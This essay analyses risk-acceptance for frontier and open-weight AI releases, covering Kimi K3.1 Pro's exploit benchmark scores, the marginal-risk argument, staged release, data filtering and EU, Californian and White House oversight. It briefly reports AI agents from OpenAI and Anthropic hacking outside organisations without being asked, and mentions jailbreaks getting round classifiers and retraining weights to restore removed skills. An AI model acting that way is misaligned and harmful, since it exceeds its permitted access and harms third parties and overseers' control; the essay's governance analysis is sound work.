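Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training and removed it from both, while keeping general coding tasks. The company also trained a version without the cuts, which let it measure their effect.

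In Moonshot's test, the model receives the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint. It succeeds if it can make the software run code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for the other models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
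| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points from K3. The cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points, which would make little difference to an attacker with a choice of targets. If success on each task were independent, the chance of failing two in a row would be about 1 percent without the cuts and 4 percent with them.

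Moonshot justified the remaining risk mainly by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. It did not want open models to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that the model would help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber abilities should spread gradually.

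The cuts matter more here than their size suggests, because they moved K3.1 Pro's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. But anyone with the weights can train K3.1 Pro on security material again, much as OpenAI's team did with gpt-oss. The 90.5 percent is a reasonable guess at what they could recover. DeepSeek's model might also improve with the same training, so it is unclear which model would score higher.

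The result here depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3, so a reviewer would see a large increase in risk when comparing it with K3 but no increase when comparing it with DeepSeek's model.

### The marginal-risk argument

The case for releasing such a model runs in six steps:

1. Attackers can already use an existing model.
2. The new model would help them no more than that one, or only slightly more.
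3. If the developer withheld the new model, they would use the existing one.
4. The release therefore adds little harm.
5. It also brings benefits to researchers, businesses and defenders.
6. The benefits outweigh the small added harm, so the developer may release the model.

The argument has force. Lawfare reports that Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, was competitive with closed models only a month or two older on structured cybersecurity tasks, although it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In such a market, a developer that holds back a model adds very little to public safety and gives up the benefits of release, which can be substantial. Outside researchers can examine an open model's parameters directly, and competition from free models holds down prices. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone else.

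The first step is weaker when the existing model is closed, because its safeguards limit what attackers can get from it. In the biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get through jailbreaks. An attacker who could not jailbreak the ordinary o3 gains more from gpt-oss than this comparison suggests. Moonshot's comparison with closed models has the same problem.

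The third step assumes that attackers will switch to the existing model. Many would, as people did when OxyContin became harder to misuse, but some would give up if it were harder to set up or more expensive to run.

Developers also tend to subtract what an existing model already provides from the new model's harm but not from its benefits. If an existing model already gives attackers 95 percent of the help they would get from the new one, it probably gives the hospital's security staff about 95 percent of the help too. A developer that makes the subtraction for harm should also make it for benefits. In the sixth step, the developer then compares a small harm with a small benefit, and the answer is much less obvious.

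### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose that open models now cause 100 expected deaths a year, and that a developer may release a new one if it raises the total by no more than 5 percent. Ten developers in turn publish a model that adds exactly that:

| Release | Expected deaths a year | Rise from the previous release | Rise from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110 | 5% | 10% |
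| 4th | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 5th | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 163 | 5% | 63% |

Every developer has followed the rule, yet the yearly toll has risen by 63 deaths. Each release is allowed to add 5 percent to a larger total, so the first adds five deaths a year and the tenth adds nearly eight. The toll doubles by the fifteenth release. DePuy's hip implant came to market through a similar chain of comparisons.

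Real increases can be much larger than 5 percent. TechInformed reports a test in which British and American government agencies had models attack a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open model for cyberattacks as of June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, from July, reached step 17, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so these figures understate the difference.

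A baseline set by closed models changes just as quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long hacking scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began solving some early in 2026, and K3 then reached the same level. Moonshot's principle of staying behind closed models that have been public for three months would have permitted far more risk in the summer of 2026 than at the start of the year, without anyone deciding that the increase was acceptable.

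Wallace and colleagues caution that developers using their method should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could bring the available models to "High" or "Critical" capability without any single large jump.

One solution is to set the baseline at a fixed date and limit the total increase from then on. If the limit in the example were 25 percent, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that the others had used up the allowance, and that refusing the release would prevent only six of the 128 deaths. But every developer in the table could say something similar, so no limit could be enforced if such complaints justified an exception.

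The baseline should still change when defenses improve. If companies patch much of their software, the same model does less harm, and the limit allows another release. A competitor's new model should never be a reason to change the baseline. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but this is a weaker check because they could approve ten such arguments in a row.

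### No second chance

Device regulators can approve a product despite some uncertainty because its maker can study patients afterwards, correct the device or recall it. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall it, because it does not know who has copies and cannot delete them. It can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. It also has no logs of private use, so it cannot count dangerous requests or how many of them it catches. Companies that run the model for paying customers can monitor those customers, and investigators may find traces of the model after an attack, but a careful attacker will use a private copy.

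A release that cannot be recalled requires much more evidence of safety beforehand, as an invented example shows. A developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous and would cause 100 deaths a year. Otherwise, the model would cause one death a year. People will use it for five years. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw a dangerous one after six months, the expected toll is 9.5 deaths. If it publishes the weights, the expected toll is 54.5. For the open release to be as safe as the closed one, testing would have to lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent.

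The difference is smaller for a rare catastrophe, because six months of monitoring would probably reveal nothing. For that kind of harm, the developer mainly loses its classifiers and its ability to close accounts by releasing the weights.

The tests also have to allow for future attackers. If the price of computing halved every year, a retraining run that costs $1 million today would cost $125,000 in three years, and attackers would have better tools. A developer that finds its model just below a capability threshold has therefore not shown that the model will stay below it.

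Independent checking tends to come too late. Maier notes that nobody outside Moonshot could verify its figures before it published the weights, and by then a bad result could not have stopped the release. Government testing of the predecessor, K3, came earlier. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the weights were still due for release. They judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. K3 still became an open-weight model, so the test gave defenders some warning but did not serve as an approval step.

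### Releasing in stages

A developer can partly make up for losing control of the weights by keeping them private for a while, so that it can watch for problems and correct them. Moonshot had 12 days to do this with K3.1 Pro, which it offered through its own apps before the weights became public on 4 November. Twelve days is very short, and would also reveal little about serious misuse, because an attacker who knows that a private copy will soon be available has no reason to leave evidence in the company's logs.

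The delay is more useful if defenders get the model first. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has restricted its Mythos 5 model to a few companies in a programme called Glasswing, which helps makers of critical infrastructure find and repair flaws in their software. The developer of an open model could do the same before publishing the weights. If defenders fixed 10 percent of the remaining flaws each week, they would have fixed about a sixth of them after 12 days and 94 percent after six months.

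The fixes can also be slow to reach users, as happened with Abbott's firmware. A head start helps less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is attractive for open models because it changes the model itself, so a user can't simply switch it off. But the evidence from these two releases is discouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material before training gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology data. That may be true, but it would also mean that removing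 the data provided little protection.

Moonshot's cuts had a clearer effect, but the model still solved 81 percent of the tasks. Much of its hacking ability probably comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Filtering may work better for biology, because a biological weapon depends more on specific facts that a model cannot work out from general skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), cited by Wallace and colleagues, report that filtering can give open models tamper-resistant safeguards. A developer that relies on filtering should retrain its filtered model on the missing material, with access to a web browser, and base its release decision on the result.

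### Defences outside the model

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High" capability, and they call for investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one published years ago.

Response teams can also become overloaded. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, who writes about open models, observes that more people and money are going into repairs. He takes reports of strain on response teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He is right that the effort is encouraging, but a team already struggling to keep up will take longer to deal with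 whatever attackers do with the next model. The developer could spare the team some of that work by delaying the release.

Waiting also makes sense if a planned law would require DNA companies to screen their orders starting next year. A developer that publishes the weights now can't take them back if the law fails to pass.

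## Acceptance criteria in European and American rules

OpenAI and Moonshot each decided for themselves that the risk of publishing a model's weights was acceptable. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to explain in writing how they make such decisions, but neither sets a limit on acceptable misuse risk. The EU can demand that a company withdraw a model, while California relies on fines and the White House relies on voluntary promises.

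### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can meet the duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission, and the rest must comply in some other way.

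The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with these risks. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must:

1. Identify the systemic risks and estimate the probability and severity of each, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
2. Define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.
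3. Explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. Apply these criteria with a safety margin.
5. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary.

A device maker follows much the same process under ISO 14971, including the separate judgment on overall risk, and it also sets its own level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the criteria have to exist in advance so that a company can't adjust its tolerance just before a release. A company can still loosen its criteria openly, since under the Code it may revise its framework if it records how and why and sends an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

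The safety margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for safeguards that people get around or switch off, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers. The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a size. Suppose a company accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its model contributes to a major attack. It estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000, a twofold margin, assuming its classifiers stop 95 percent of attackers. If a new jailbreak cut that to 80 percent, four times as many attackers would get through, and the chance would rise to 1 in 5,000, twice what the company accepts.

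After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also report to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and it must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. This reporting requirement is one of the best provisions in the Code because it gives the AI Office something definite to check.

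The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

Three of these figures also appear in Europe's deadlines for medical devices. The deadlines for AI models start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they don't cover misuse that nobody traces to a model.

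The Code exempts companies from some duties based on how their model compares with another. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company need not give evaluators this access or send the usual six-monthly update. This resembles DePuy's route to market, although the AI company must show that the reference model itself meets set criteria. The Code's duties to protect a model from theft also don't apply if a more capable model is available for download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and it makes sense here because few thieves would steal a model worse than one they can get for free.

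### Acceptable residual risk, but for other products

The AI Act regulates residual risk in the language of product safety. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the text of the law as amended, requires a provider to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard and from the whole system "is judged to be acceptable". It sets the same order of preference for safeguards as ISO 14971 and requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

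But Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, which are products for certain sensitive uses, such as grading exams or controlling a power supply. If a company built exam-grading software on a general-purpose model, the software would have to comply with Article 9. If someone asked the same model about pathogens through an ordinary chat app, the Code would apply instead. Article 9 also doesn't specify who judges the risk or by what standard.

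The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. The EU's Official Journal published the amending law on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law postponed the main requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU laws (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission must also give the AI Office adequate staff and money, according to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments.

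### What the Commission can do to a developer

The European Commission can demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also allows the Commission to ask a company for extra safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

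The law calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the European Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission has begun with its milder powers, and prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August and that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern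 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so these were not cases of misuse, but they could settle how early the Commission may intervene. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient, while some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model until it goes on sale.

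### What OpenAI and Google call acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It states that if residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels, the model is not deployed" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". This is nearly circular, because the risk is acceptable once OpenAI has minimised it sufficiently, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

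The framework is more definite about severity. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's Canvey Island criterion uses almost the same death threshold, 50, but adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI gives no frequency, so nobody can tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident or only 1 in a million.

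OpenAI's tiers also avoid one problem with measuring marginal risk. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a competitor's new model can't make OpenAI's look safer. Competitors can still affect the safeguards, however, because *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to announce any such change, check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

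Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model could go on general release "only after the appropriate corporate governance body determines the safety case" to be adequate for each critical capability level (Google's term for a capability threshold) the model had reached. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a version 3.0 from that September. Requiring a safety case is a good start, but Google's rule let the company judge its own case, whereas a British offshore operator has to convince HSE that its case is adequate.

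### Does anybody state a level?

The quotation from Google's rule comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that gives its authors' own views. They examined five developers' frameworks as of early 2025, including OpenAI's older 2023 version, and objected that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan to quantify it. They would welcome even numbers that critics attacked, because people could then argue about the beliefs behind a release.

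The first half of the objection still holds for what OpenAI and Anthropic publish. OpenAI's new framework refers to acceptable levels several times but never gives one, though it is a public summary and the AI Office may know more than the public does. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports use ratings such as "low" without defining them. The second half is somewhat less true than it was. OpenAI says it now estimates the probability and severity of harm from several risks, and Anthropic has published ranges for new weapons. But these estimates can't serve as acceptance criteria until someone sets a limit on how high they may be.

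Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found the same gap across the industry. In December 2025 they scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had defined the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining risk tolerances, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

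Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
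| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The bottom of the table is worrying for anyone who hopes to start from recognised good practice, as ALARP does. A developer could fix much of its governance by copying competitors, but hardly any of them have a good way of deciding how much risk to accept.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had committed to on paper, which may be better or worse than what they do. They recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring took subjective judgment. They did the work at SaferAI and used its earlier proposal as the benchmark, so a company that manages risk differently could lose marks unfairly. Several frameworks have also changed since. Still, even a generous marker would struggle to find a stated risk tolerance in OpenAI's current text.

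### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

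Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with a turnover of €50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. The rule also gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to keep it below 1 in 10,000.

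At the federal level, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed with a White House task force that each would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January.

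A company that misses these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

Auditors could still do a lot of good. One who tested every route to Claude might have found the contractors' platforms months earlier. But an auditor checks a company against a standard. If the standard requires working classifiers, the auditor can confirm that they work, but without an acceptance criterion has no basis for judging whether the remaining risk is low enough.

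### Who can refuse the argument?

| Who reviews it | When | Can a release go ahead without their approval? | Powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for high-risk devices | Before sale | No | Can order a recall |
| HSE, for offshore installations | Before operation | No | Can take enforcement action |
| European Commission | Usually by the day of release | Yes | Can seek safeguards, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines |
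| California | After the company publishes its framework | Yes | Can seek fines |
| White House task force | No fixed point | Yes | No penalties under the accord |

Of the AI bodies, only the Commission can reject a developer's reasoning and enforce that decision. A device manufacturer has to persuade the regulator before it can sell, as EnteroMedics did with FDA for Maestro, but an AI model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. Before it can require new safeguards, the Commission has to evaluate the model and substantiate a concern, while the developer holds most of the evidence.

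Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends its main reasons straight away. If the Office objects after release, its objection can still prevent most of the harm from fraud when the model runs on the company's own servers, but it would do little about an open-weight model or a biological attack.

The Commission has legal powers, but it also needs enough people to read the reports. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter thought the AI Office's safety unit had too few experts and wanted it to grow to 100 staff. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited leading specialists by paying more and hiring faster, even though it had no regulation to enforce and no power to refuse a release.

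### Should a public authority set the level?

The people a model puts at risk did not choose the developer's risk tolerance, and they cannot vote out its directors the way Canvey Island's residents could vote out ministers. No company can have that kind of legitimacy, however carefully it reasons.

A public criterion would also be more consistent. The Code's drafters assumed that its systemic-risk rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. If each company privately accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 670, a level nobody had approved. A common limit would also help careful companies and remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to act alone.

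Legislators have good reasons not to write a numerical risk limit into law yet. The middle half of experts' forecasts of a major epidemic spans a factor of 200, so whether a company passed could depend on which forecaster it chose. AI also changes faster than legislation. The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold covered a handful of models when the law passed, but the Code's drafters cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. A risk limit tied to today's tests could become outdated in the same way.

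Competition between countries is a harder objection to a public limit. If the EU alone set a strict limit, a developer might sell elsewhere, leaving Europeans with fewer benefits and much the same danger, since an attacker can use the model from abroad. This is a good argument for agreeing on limits internationally, and the 27 countries that promised at Seoul to work on shared thresholds have already accepted that principle. It is a weaker argument for having no public limit, because every country could make it and wait for the others.

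These objections apply mainly to a binding number. HSE's tolerability limits are only guidance, and AI regulators could likewise publish, as guidance, a rough figure for the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. They could review it every two years, the interval the Code's drafters suggested for the Code itself. Elected politicians should choose the figure, because how much danger the public should tolerate is a political question. The AI Office could then work out which tests and safeguards would count as evidence that a model meets it, and companies would argue that each of their models does.

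Without waiting for that figure, the Commission can already ask each developer what probability it had in mind when it called a risk acceptable. It can then publish the range of answers without names, as far as confidentiality allows. If one company's figure were a hundred times another's, both would need to explain their choice.
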